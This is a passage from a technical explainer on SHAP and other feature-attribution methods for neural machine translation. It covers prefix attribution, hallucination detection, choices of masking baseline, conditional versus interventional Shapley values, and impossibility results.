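A score of zero for "es" is less of a failure if the reader looks at the whole translation. If ℓ is the log-probability instead of the library's log odds, the direct effects add up to the change for the whole translation:

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x')=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')\bigr]$$

In the made-up example, the singular English lowers the log-probability of "Los" by log(0.98/0.05), or about 3, and doesn't change the log-probabilities of the other tokens. The probability of "Los transformadores" therefore falls by a factor of about 20. Because the whole drop occurs at "Los", attributing it to "es" as well would count it twice.

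So a source token's summed scores include its influence through the prefix, but only on the probability of this exact translation. They don't show what the model would have written instead, and they can't explain "es" on its own.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this sum in their method for language models. They measure how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when they mask the context, then divide the change among the context tokens, giving negative scores to tokens that made the response less likely. Their scores did better than the alternatives in deletion tests on most of their retrieval and reasoning tasks, but they didn't test translation.

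### Giving the prefix a share

We can't tell whether "es" depended on "Los" unless the prefix tokens get scores too. The Shapley formula allows this, since prefix tokens could be players alongside the source tokens. But researchers studying how much translation models rely on the source versus the prefix have mostly traced each one's influence through the network's layers instead.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the model's raw score for its top choice of next token and passes that amount backwards, layer by layer, without losing any of it. In a simple layer, neuron j passes its relevance R_j back to the neurons i that feed it in proportion to their positive inputs:

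$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}+b_j^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is the value of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, b_j is a constant that the layer adds, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes to the encoder and from there to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. After scaling, the source and prefix shares add up to 1 at every step.

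Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French models, averaging across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. It was higher in models with more training data. When they replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even if the replacement was only one token long. SHAP creates a similar mismatch when it masks part of the source, because the decoder still receives a fluent Spanish prefix that the remaining English may not support.

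In this method, the researchers ignored negative contributions because including them didn't give "reasonable contribution patterns" when they looked at the results. This choice is somewhat suspect because it rests on how plausible the results looked, and it could hide evidence that the model really used against a token.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which works forwards. The output of an attention block at one position is very nearly a sum of vectors, one from each input position. ALTI+ measures how close each of those vectors comes to the output:

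$$c_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

where x̃ᵢ is the output at position i, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part that came from position j, and the double bars add up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Multiplying these shares along every path through the layers, and adding up the paths, gives each source and prefix token its share of the final vector.

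In a Spanish–English example, the method traced "Williams" largely to "Mr." and "into" to "introducing", both in the prefix. SHAP's default can't show this kind of dependence. Ferrando and colleagues also compared the shares from one decoder layer with human word alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 38.8%, against 47.7% for the raw attention weights. That makes the shares more plausible than attention weights, though not necessarily more faithful.

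Unlike SHAP, ALTI+ gives the same shares whether we are explaining "Los" or "El", because it stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model turns that vector into probabilities. It also has no negative scores. SHAP's scores of −0.11 and 5.11 are at least effects on the log odds of a particular token.

Even perfect prefix scores would trace "es" back only to "Los". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, chain the scores together to continue back to the prompt. They score every generated token against the prompt and all earlier generated tokens, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path. If "Los" had a 0.8 share in "es", and "ers" had a 0.6 share in "Los", this path would give "ers" a 0.48 share in "es".

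They tested the idea on four language models with question answering, arithmetic and fact listing, scoring whole sentences rather than tokens. In deletion tests, each method's chained scores beat its unchained scores in all 80 comparisons reported for the main experiments. The average improvement was 11% for question answering and fact listing, and 16% for arithmetic. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images as well as text.

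However, chaining multiplies two shares, which assumes that the information "Los" got from a source token is the same information "es" got from "Los". "Transform" scored 1.97 for "Los", perhaps because the Spanish noun is masculine and the article has to agree. Chaining would pass part of that score on to "es", which depends on the article's number, not its gender. Only changing the English and translating again can establish how the source affected "es" through "Los".

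### When the translation loses touch with the source

Translation models occasionally hallucinate, producing fluent or repetitive output that is largely or wholly unrelated to the source. A method that correctly measures the source's contribution should give it a low score in these cases, so hallucinations are a useful way to check the method without word alignments.

Early evidence came from hallucinations that researchers provoked. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix and kept the cases in which a decent translation turned into an unrelated one. As expected, the source's share of the attribution dropped. But because the prefix was corrupted, this result may not show how the model behaves naturally.

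In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that a German–English model had produced without deliberate provocation. They used 3,415 translations that earlier detectors had picked out as suspicious, 323 of which annotators had judged to be hallucinations. For each translation, they averaged the source's share over all the target tokens. The table compares this average with the model's own log-probability and with LaBSE, a separate model that measures whether two sentences have similar meanings. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

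| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | Precision | Fully detached: AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting output with no connection to the source, but it was no real improvement when all hallucinations were counted. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the score is averaged over the sentence, so a few hallucinated words barely change the mean of a long one.

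*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) applied integrated gradients, which adds up the output's gradients between a blank input and the real one, to a Romanian–English model. At each step, the scores were concentrated on fewer source tokens in good translations than in very bad ones, which the researchers treated as hallucinated. The scores' entropy, a measure of spread, averaged 3.51 in good translations and 3.91 in very bad ones, but the two groups overlap a lot because the standard deviations were about 0.5. A classifier that used such features to label single tokens reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.61.

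The researchers then trained the model further with a penalty on high entropy. They had no reference translations, so they computed BLEU by translating the output back into Romanian. BLEU rose to 38.25, compared with 28.90 for the same model after further training without the penalty. The gain suggests that the scores track something relevant to the model's behaviour, though a penalty can help training for other reasons.

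Xu and colleagues provoked hallucinations with typos, capitals and extra tokens. Relevance propagation gave the source a slightly *higher* share in these hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1. The more noticeable difference was that the model drew on the same few source tokens at every step, whereas in a normal translation the important ones change as the sentence proceeds.

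This can be consistent with the wider spread that Tang and colleagues found, because they measured spread at each step, while Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over steps before checking how concentrated they were. A good translation can depend on one or two source tokens at a time and still use the whole sentence evenly by the end, while a hallucination's scores can be spread over more tokens at each step but stay on the same tokens throughout.

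A small classifier built on these patterns detected natural hallucinations with an AUC of 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. Without the features that measured how static the patterns were, the AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0. Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of the two test sets, far more than in ordinary use. Among 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 cases the classifier ranked as most likely to be hallucinations were real ones.

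*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, weakened several of these claims. Professional translators annotated the output of one multilingual model in 18 translation directions. *OTTAWA* (2024), a later detection study that used the data, counts 2,865 examples. Conclusions drawn from a single language pair mostly did not hold for other pairs. Log-probability detected hallucinated sentences more consistently than ALTI+, but ALTI+ was better at finding the individual hallucinated words.

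None of these studies tested SHAP, but *HalOmi* tested a word-level detector that is close to it. The detector takes a target token's log-probability given the real source and subtracts its log-probability given an empty one. A row of SHAP scores adds up to the same difference, apart from the scale and the choice of blank. In languages with plenty of training data, the detector identified hallucinated words better than log-probability alone.

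But "es" would look like a hallucination by this measure, because its row adds up to slightly less than zero. Tang and colleagues had the same problem. Their classifier often wrongly flagged word endings, frequent words and conjunctions, probably because the model had relied on the prefix for them. We can't tell from a row of low scores alone whether the model ignored the source or had already used it a token or two earlier.

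### What the search chose between

Holding the translation fixed also hides how the model arrived at it. Suppose a beam search compares two candidates. One starts with "Los" at a probability of 0.4 and continues with a probability of 0.9, for a total of 0.36. The other starts with "El" at 0.6 and continues with 0.5, for a total of 0.30. The search returns the "Los" translation even though "El" was the likelier first word. SHAP's row for "Los" would divide the change in that word's log odds, from the blank-source value to −0.4, among the English tokens. But "Los" is in the output because the tokens after it were likely enough to give its translation a higher total than the "El" translation, which SHAP never scores.

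If both candidates are available, an analyst can use the difference between their total log-probabilities as the value function, which gives a contrastive explanation of whole sentences. This explanation still leaves out candidates that the search discarded early and any rules that it imposed. *HalOmi* used a common set of rules: a beam of five candidates, no unknown-word markers, no repeated sequence of four tokens, and a maximum length of three times the source plus five tokens. When such a rule blocks the most likely token, the model outputs another one, and no score for a source token can account for that change.

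Some systems use a second model to choose among candidate translations. To reduce hallucinations, Dale and colleagues generated ten or more candidates per sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used a separate scorer to choose one. They tested this on 200 sentences, more than half of which had originally led to hallucinations. Choosing with COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality, raised the proportion of correct translations from 20% to 54%, and choosing with LaBSE raised it to 56%. Choosing the candidate with the highest source share under ALTI+ raised it to 49%.

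The translation model was the same in every case, and much of the improvement came from the scorer's choice among the model's sentences. SHAP would return the same scores for the chosen sentence no matter which scorer had picked it.

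## Does hiding a source word show what that word contributed?

Hiding a source word shows how the model's output changes when something else takes the word's place, which isn't quite the same as what the word contributed. Even deleting the word creates a different sentence, with its neighbours now next to each other. Every SHAP score therefore compares the original sentence with versions that contain a replacement, and depends on the replacement as well as the word.

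### What can stand in for a missing word?

Researchers have used at least six stand-ins. Suppose the hidden word is "choice" in "the model of choice for NLP problems".

| Stand-in | What the model receives | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | "the model of ... for NLP problems" | What if the text had a visible gap here? |
| Deletion | "the model of for NLP problems" | What if the writer had left the word out? |
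| Unknown-word, mask or padding token | A special symbol in the word's place | What if this position held a symbol with no meaning of its own? |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in the word's place | What if the position carried no values at all? (No written sentence does this.) |
| Attention mask | The whole sentence, but no other position can draw on "choice" | What if the network could not use this position? |
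| Sampled words | "the model of interest for NLP problems", and similar | What if the writer had used another word that fits? |

By default, the library fills each gap with an ellipsis and, as SHAP's documentation notes, doesn't average over alternatives.

A substitute for a hidden word is easier to justify if it appeared in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained on text in which many tokens were replaced by a mask symbol, so the symbol is a sensible baseline for that model. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no such symbol. According to the paper, these models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information.

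A stand-in can also disrupt the sentence more in one place than in another. Deleting "rapidly" from the demonstration's sentence leaves it grammatical, but deleting "choice" does not. If "choice" then gets the higher score, some of the difference may come from the broken grammar.

### A second baseline can reverse the ranking

In the two-token game from the first section, A scored 4 and B scored 2. We can keep the model, the sentence and the log odds of 4 for the complete source, and change only the stand-in.

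| Visible tokens | Log odds, first stand-in | Log odds, second stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 2 |
| B only | −1 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| **Score of A** | **4** | **1** |
| **Score of B** | **2** | **2** |

With the second stand-in, revealing A adds 1 whether it comes first (2 − 1) or last (4 − 3), and revealing B adds 2 either way. Both sets of scores are exact Shapley values, but B's score is half of A's with the first stand-in and twice A's with the second.

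Word A could rank above word B when the stand-in for a hidden word is "...", but below B when it is a sampled word. The most likely replacements for A might be near-synonyms that support the same translation, so replacing A would have little effect. A reader who sees only "A: 4, B: 2" can't tell that the order depends on the choice of stand-in.

How a word is hidden seems to matter in a real translation model. He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, ranked the words of Chinese sentences by importance, then deleted the top few, set their vectors to zero, or swapped in other words of the same part of speech. Deletion lowered the quality of the English translations most, followed by zero vectors. The swaps did the least harm, even though they produced nonsense like "colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

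All three operations remove the original word. If only its meaning mattered, they should have done about equal harm, or the swaps should have done more, since they add a wrong meaning. The most likely reason the swaps did less harm is that they kept the sentence grammatical. But the researchers measured quality with BLEU, which drops only slightly for one wrong word in an otherwise intact sentence, so the comparison probably understates the harm from the swaps somewhat.

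### When the model reacts to the damage

Translation models learn mostly from complete sentences, so a sentence full of gaps is unlike most of their training data. That data probably includes ellipses, but in ordinary writing an ellipsis marks a pause or a cut, and the correct translation of "..." is usually "...". When SHAP hides "Transform", the source begins "...ers have rapidly become". A model that copies the ellipsis would start with "..." instead of "Los", and the log odds of "Los" would fall even if the model didn't need "Transform" to choose the article. This effect may account for some of the 1.97 that "Transform" scores for "Los".

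When little of the source is left, a model may also predict whatever commonly follows the target prefix, or produce output unrelated to the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) calls this a "hallucination under perturbation" when a slight change to the source causes it, as misspellings did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. SHAP's masking usually damages the sentence much more. Teacher forcing keeps the decoder from drifting over several words, but the probabilities for the next word can still collapse.

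The linearity of Shapley values makes it possible to write down how the two effects mix. Let v*(S) be the log odds from an ideal model that treats a gap purely as missing information, and let r(S) be the real model's extra reaction to the damage:

$$v(S)=v^{*}(S)+r(S)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(v^{*})+\phi_i(r)$$

The complete sentence is undamaged, so r(N) = 0, and by the efficiency property of Shapley values the second parts add up to −r(∅). If a blank source lowers the log odds of "Los" by 3 only because the model prefers to start with an ellipsis, the English tokens' scores include a total of 3 extra points unrelated to Spanish articles. We can't separate the reported scores into the two parts, because computing v* would require a model that nobody has.

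### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed early on, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, that models can behave strangely on fragments of an input. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recomputing the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the model kept its original answer. They tested one model that answers questions about a passage, one that answers questions about an image, and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

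The inputs shrank to about two words on average, with little loss of confidence. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. But on 200 passage questions that the model had answered correctly, human accuracy (an F1 score) fell from 81 with the full question to 32 with the reduced one. When people chose between the reduced questions and ones with words removed at random, they picked the reduced ones only 54% of the time.

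This doesn't always make the scores wrong. Another question asked where the Broncos, one of two teams in the passage, had practised. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model's answer and confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the explanation method, and they are right, because a low score for "Broncos" is faithful if the output didn't depend on it. The fragments left after more words are deleted are a greater problem for SHAP. If the model is unsure when the question is blank and 91% confident when it contains only "did", every order in which "did" is added first gives that word nearly all the credit.

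Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced inputs. The passage model's accuracy on normal questions didn't drop, and the shortest question that preserved its answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". These models were recurrent networks, the older design that transformers replaced, and none of them translated, so the numbers don't apply to current translation models.

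### Is there anything wrong with an off-distribution input?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that if a single trained model's confidence falls when part of its input is replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. A model trained on the altered input would be a different model. They therefore consider it too weak an objection to say that the model's behaviour on damaged sentences isn't its "real" behaviour.

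Their own objection is that readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but training barely constrains a model's output on inputs unlike any in the data. That output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that initialised the network. Their example is a classifier trained on single words. Hiding the only word always leaves the same lone mask token, which the classifier never saw in training, yet every explanation is measured against the classifier's output for that token. SHAP's rows for a translation all start from the output for a lone "...", so the same objection applies to them.

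Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove words. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy. They hid the same tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and the attention mask. It was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and averaging over words suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

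Accuracy isn't a clean measure of how natural an input is, so that last result is less damaging to natural replacements than it looks. A plausible substitute can change the correct answer. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a film review, a good classifier should change its verdict, but the experiment would count that change as an error.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on damaged inputs too. They added a copy of each training example with between half and 95% of its tokens hidden and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between stand-ins. Deletion tests have the same problem, and their results also changed, often by a lot.

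It's hard to see how to copy this for translation. The label would be the complete translation, so the model would learn to write whole sentences from fragments, which comes close to training it to hallucinate. And if the retrained model isn't the one users rely on, its explanations describe the wrong model.

Later researchers have called the problem "missingness bias" and looked for fixes that need less computation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) measures the bias by how much the mix of predicted classes changes when parts of the inputs are hidden. In one example, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

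The method corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces z, the list of raw scores the model gives to its possible answers, with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the complete input. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. The language tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder-only model, on multiple-choice medical questions.

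However, the evidence that the correction also improves SHAP's explanations comes from the brain scans. The correction is also harder to apply to translation because W has m² entries for m possible answers. That is 16 entries for four answer options, but 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues warn about overfitting in this situation and suggest using only the diagonal of W. This simpler version may not work equally well on a translation model, and the resulting scores would describe the model plus its correction.

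### Which average is the right one?

Lundberg and Lee's general theory avoids a single stand-in by averaging over possible contents of the gaps. Researchers disagree about which contents to average over. The two main proposals are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where f is the model's output, x_S is the visible part of the input, and X with the subscript S̄ is the random content of the gaps. The *conditional* value function on the left fills the gaps with content that is likely given the visible words. "The model of ___" would get "choice" or "interest". The *interventional* one on the right draws the content without regard to the visible words, for example from the same positions in some other sentence, so the gap might get "Tuesday".

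Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with interventional values. Seeing one feature gives us information about the others, but *setting* one input of a program leaves its other inputs unchanged. To find out what the program's output depends on, we need to know the effect of setting an input.

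Their example has two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Interventional values give the whole 1/2 to the first feature. Conditional values give 1/4 to each, because knowing the second feature is enough to know the first.

The same thing can happen with "Los". Suppose a model chooses the article only from the noun ending "ers" and never uses "have". Suppose also that the log odds of "Los" are 4 for a plural noun and −4 for a singular one, that plural and singular nouns are equally common, and that "have" occurs only with plural nouns.

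| Visible tokens | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "ers" only | 4 | 4 |
| "have" only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Score of "ers"** | **2** | **4** |
| **Score of "have"** | **2** | **0** |

When only "have" is visible, the conditional method fills in the hidden text with plural nouns, so "have" gets half the credit for a choice the model made without using it.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same behaviour in real data. A linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features used only three of them, but conditional values gave non-zero scores to the other seven. The null-player axiom still holds because it applies to the value function, and "have" does change the value function in the table above.

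Sundararajan and Najmi recommend replacing each hidden feature with its value in one fixed baseline input, which they call Baseline Shapley. The library treats text similarly, using "..." as the baseline. Under its default setting, a token gets zero if it doesn't change the output in any of the masked sentences. But "have" could still get credit, as it did in the demonstration (1.90). A real model that ignores "have" when it can read the noun might use it to guess the number when the noun is hidden. The model would then fill the gap itself, much as the conditional method does, and "have" would get credit for an influence it has only in masked sentences.

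*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither conditional nor interventional values are right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the scores are meant to describe the model or the patterns in the data. Someone auditing a lending model may want a high score for race if the model ignores race but uses postcodes that reveal it, and conditional values can give one. Interventional values are the better target for explaining what a translation depended on, since a word that the model ignores should get a score of zero.

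However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that interventional values require off-distribution inputs, and conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related. For text, that model is a language model with errors of its own.

The terms also vary. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls filling the gaps with independent draws a "random baseline" and reserves "interventional" for draws that follow the causal structure of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper with Shapley scores state which value function it used, which would prevent much confusion.

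### Putting real words in the gap

The main fix for text is to replace words with other words, so that the model always receives something like a normal sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this for translation in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017). They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a point in a numerical space and turns nearby points back into similar sentences. They used it to generate 100 variants of each English sentence, had the variants translated, and estimated which source words went with which target words. Their method needs only the translations, so they could apply it to a commercial system, a neural model of their own and a human translator.

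They also planted a false pattern to see if the method would find it. They added "However" to the start of the English sentence in about 6,000 English–French training pairs where the French used the informal "tu", then added a million pairs without "However". The trained model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "Tu peux penser". The method strongly linked "However" to "tu" and "peux", and the model switched to the formal register when the researchers removed "However" and translated again. This is only one example, but it gives us good reason to believe the explanation in this case.

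*Perturbation-based QE* (Dinh and Niehues, 2023) uses a simpler technique to find unreliable words in translations. It hides one source word at a time, uses a language model to generate 30 words that fit the gap, and translates all 30 sentences. If a target word changes between a few alternatives, the method counts the hidden word as an influence on that target word.

In one case, an English–German model translated "housekeeper" with the feminine "Haushälterin", although the sentence referred to the housekeeper as "he". Replacing "he" made no difference, but replacing "chief", "gave", "tip", "was" or "helpful" sometimes produced the masculine form. In another case, the model translated "coach", meaning a bus, as "Trainer", but wrote "Bus" when "offer" was replaced with "rent" or "reserve". Results like these are easy to interpret because each includes an actual English sentence and the model's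 German translation.

The method takes more computation than masking. Trying 30 replacements for each of 20 source words requires 600 new translations, whereas SHAP's default limit is 500 scoring passes, and generating a translation takes longer than scoring an existing one. Averaging over 30 fillings for each of SHAP's 500 masked sentences would take 15,000 passes. The variational autoencoder also has to be trained first, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as notoriously hard for text. He et al. found Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method so complicated to implement that they used attention scores instead.

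Natural replacements also bring back the dispute over averages, because a language model chooses them based on the visible words, which makes them conditional. Replacing one word at a time avoids the most serious problem, which is giving credit to a word that the translation model ignores. If the translation model ignores "have", changing "have" alone doesn't change the output. "Have" can get false credit only when other words are hidden too, as they are in a Shapley calculation.

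Replacing a single word can also understate what it contributed. Given "Transformers ___ rapidly become the model of choice", a language model will suggest "have" again, or another verb that suits a plural subject, and hardly ever "has". The translation would therefore keep its plural forms even if the translation model relied heavily on "have" to produce them.

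## Can one number per word describe how words act together?

One number per word can't show whether a model needs two words together or whether either one is enough, because the words can get the same scores in both cases. The smallest example has two source words, A and B, and a value v that is 1 if the model produces a particular target word and 0 if it doesn't.

| Visible words | Game 1: both needed | Game 2: either is enough |
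|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Loss when A alone is hidden | 1 | 0 |

SHAP credits the word added second if the output requires both words, and the word added first if either is enough. Each word comes first in half the orders, so averaging over them gives both words a score of 0.5 in either case. Yet hiding one word from the complete sentence destroys the output when both are required and changes nothing when either is enough.

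An idiom works like the first game. "She kicked the bucket" can become "Estiró la pata", a Spanish idiom for dying that literally means "she stretched the leg". A model needs both "kicked" and "bucket" to get to "pata", since either word alone suggests a literal kick or bucket. Gender can work like the second game. For "Exhausted, Maria went home to her children", the model's first word has to be the feminine "Agotada" or the masculine "Agotado", so no earlier Spanish word can settle the gender. Either "Maria" or "her" is enough to indicate the feminine form.

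These cases are idealised, and a real model's log odds would usually fall between them. The "Los" row in SHAP's demonstration may be one of these cases. Both "ers" (5.11) and "have" (1.90) indicate a plural subject, but the scores don't show whether the model would still have written "Los" with only one of them. For that sentence, the Shapley formula reduces the log odds of about a million masked versions to twenty scores and a base value, so a huge number of different models must share any given set of scores.

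### What the average leaves out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al.) traces part of the problem to the linearity axiom, which it calls additivity. Without this axiom, the Shapley value is no longer the only solution that satisfies the remaining axioms, and the paper quotes game theorists who call the axiom "mathematically convenient". The axiom suits models that add up independent features. In such a model, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its weight times its distance from its average, which most people would call its contribution.

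A single score per feature describes products much less well. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. As in the first game, the expected output is zero until the last feature is known, so SHAP gives every feature an equal share, f(x)/d, whatever its value. If the two features are 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues also show that scores depend on what counts as a separate player. If the sentence in the first game gains a third word, C, that can replace B, A's score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If instead the tokenizer splits B into two pieces and the model needs both, A's score falls to 1/3. The model needs A in every case. SHAP's default tree keeps A at 1/2 after the split if it happens to group the two pieces of B together.

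Their other example concerns how people explain a beetle's long wings, which grow only at certain temperatures and only if the beetle has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature because it was necessary, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. This is the same game as the one with the replaceable word, so the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The ranking matches people's preference, which weakens the example as a criticism of SHAP. But the score of 2/3 doesn't show that the temperature was indispensable.

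It would help here to report two numbers per word, the effect of revealing the word first and the effect of hiding it from the complete sentence. For each word, these are 0 and 1 in the first game, and 1 and 0 in the second. With two words, the Shapley value is the average of these numbers, so it is 1/2 in both games and doesn't show whether a word is enough on its own or necessary.

### What does the impossibility theorem rule out?

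Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about this kind of loss in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is linear and complete (that is, meets the efficiency condition), including SHAP and integrated gradients. Scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input.

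"Random guessing" has a specific meaning here. Suppose someone looks at the scores and answers yes or no to a question such as "Would the output rise if this feature increased?" Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when yes is right, and specificity is the chance of answering no when no is right. A person who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee more than this trade-off:

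$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The guarantee has to hold for every model in a fairly rich class, and the class of neural networks is easily rich enough. So the theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't imply that the scores are random, or that they mislead people about most models.

When a model has a single feature, the SHAP score is the difference between the model's output and its average output, so it doesn't show how the output would change if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues consider the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so completeness requires a score of 2. The model f(x) = 2x has the same output at x = 1 and the same average, so it gets the same score. But increasing x from 1 lowers the output of the first model and raises that of the second.

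SHAP scores satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from such scores. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

SHAP's scores for a translation are complete, with "..." as the baseline, and linear as long as the library has enough runs to finish its tree. Otherwise, which groups stay unsplit depends on the model's outputs, so the scores for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of their scores.

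A bigger difference is in the inputs. Sentences have no equivalent of increasing x by a tiny amount, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images. But the argument still works in a discrete form, where the question is whether hiding A would change the output. The correct answer differs between the two games, but the scores are 0.5 and 0.5 in both, so any rule based on the scores must return "yes" equally often in both. If it returns "yes" with probability q, its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q, the same as guessing at random.

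The effect of replacing a word is even harder to predict. SHAP runs the model on masked versions of the sentence, and none of these replaces "bucket" with "pail". Two models could agree on every masked version, and so get identical scores, but translate the "pail" sentence differently. Any method that uses only masked versions has this problem, whether or not it is complete and linear.

The theorem does not cover every case. If a model's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each word, each score is exactly the effect of hiding that word, whatever else is hidden. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes to numerical inputs, though nobody can edit a sentence by a very small amount. The theorem also doesn't limit what someone can learn by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the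 model repeatedly to find out. For "pail", one new translation is enough.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the top score

Huang and Marques-Silva, who work on explaining models with formal logic, raised a separate criticism. They first argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree with four features that can each be 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, so it outputs 0 for the input 0, 0, 0, 0.

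As long as features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the output is 0 regardless of feature 1. Changing any one of those three features flips the output. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the current output. The only such set here is features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

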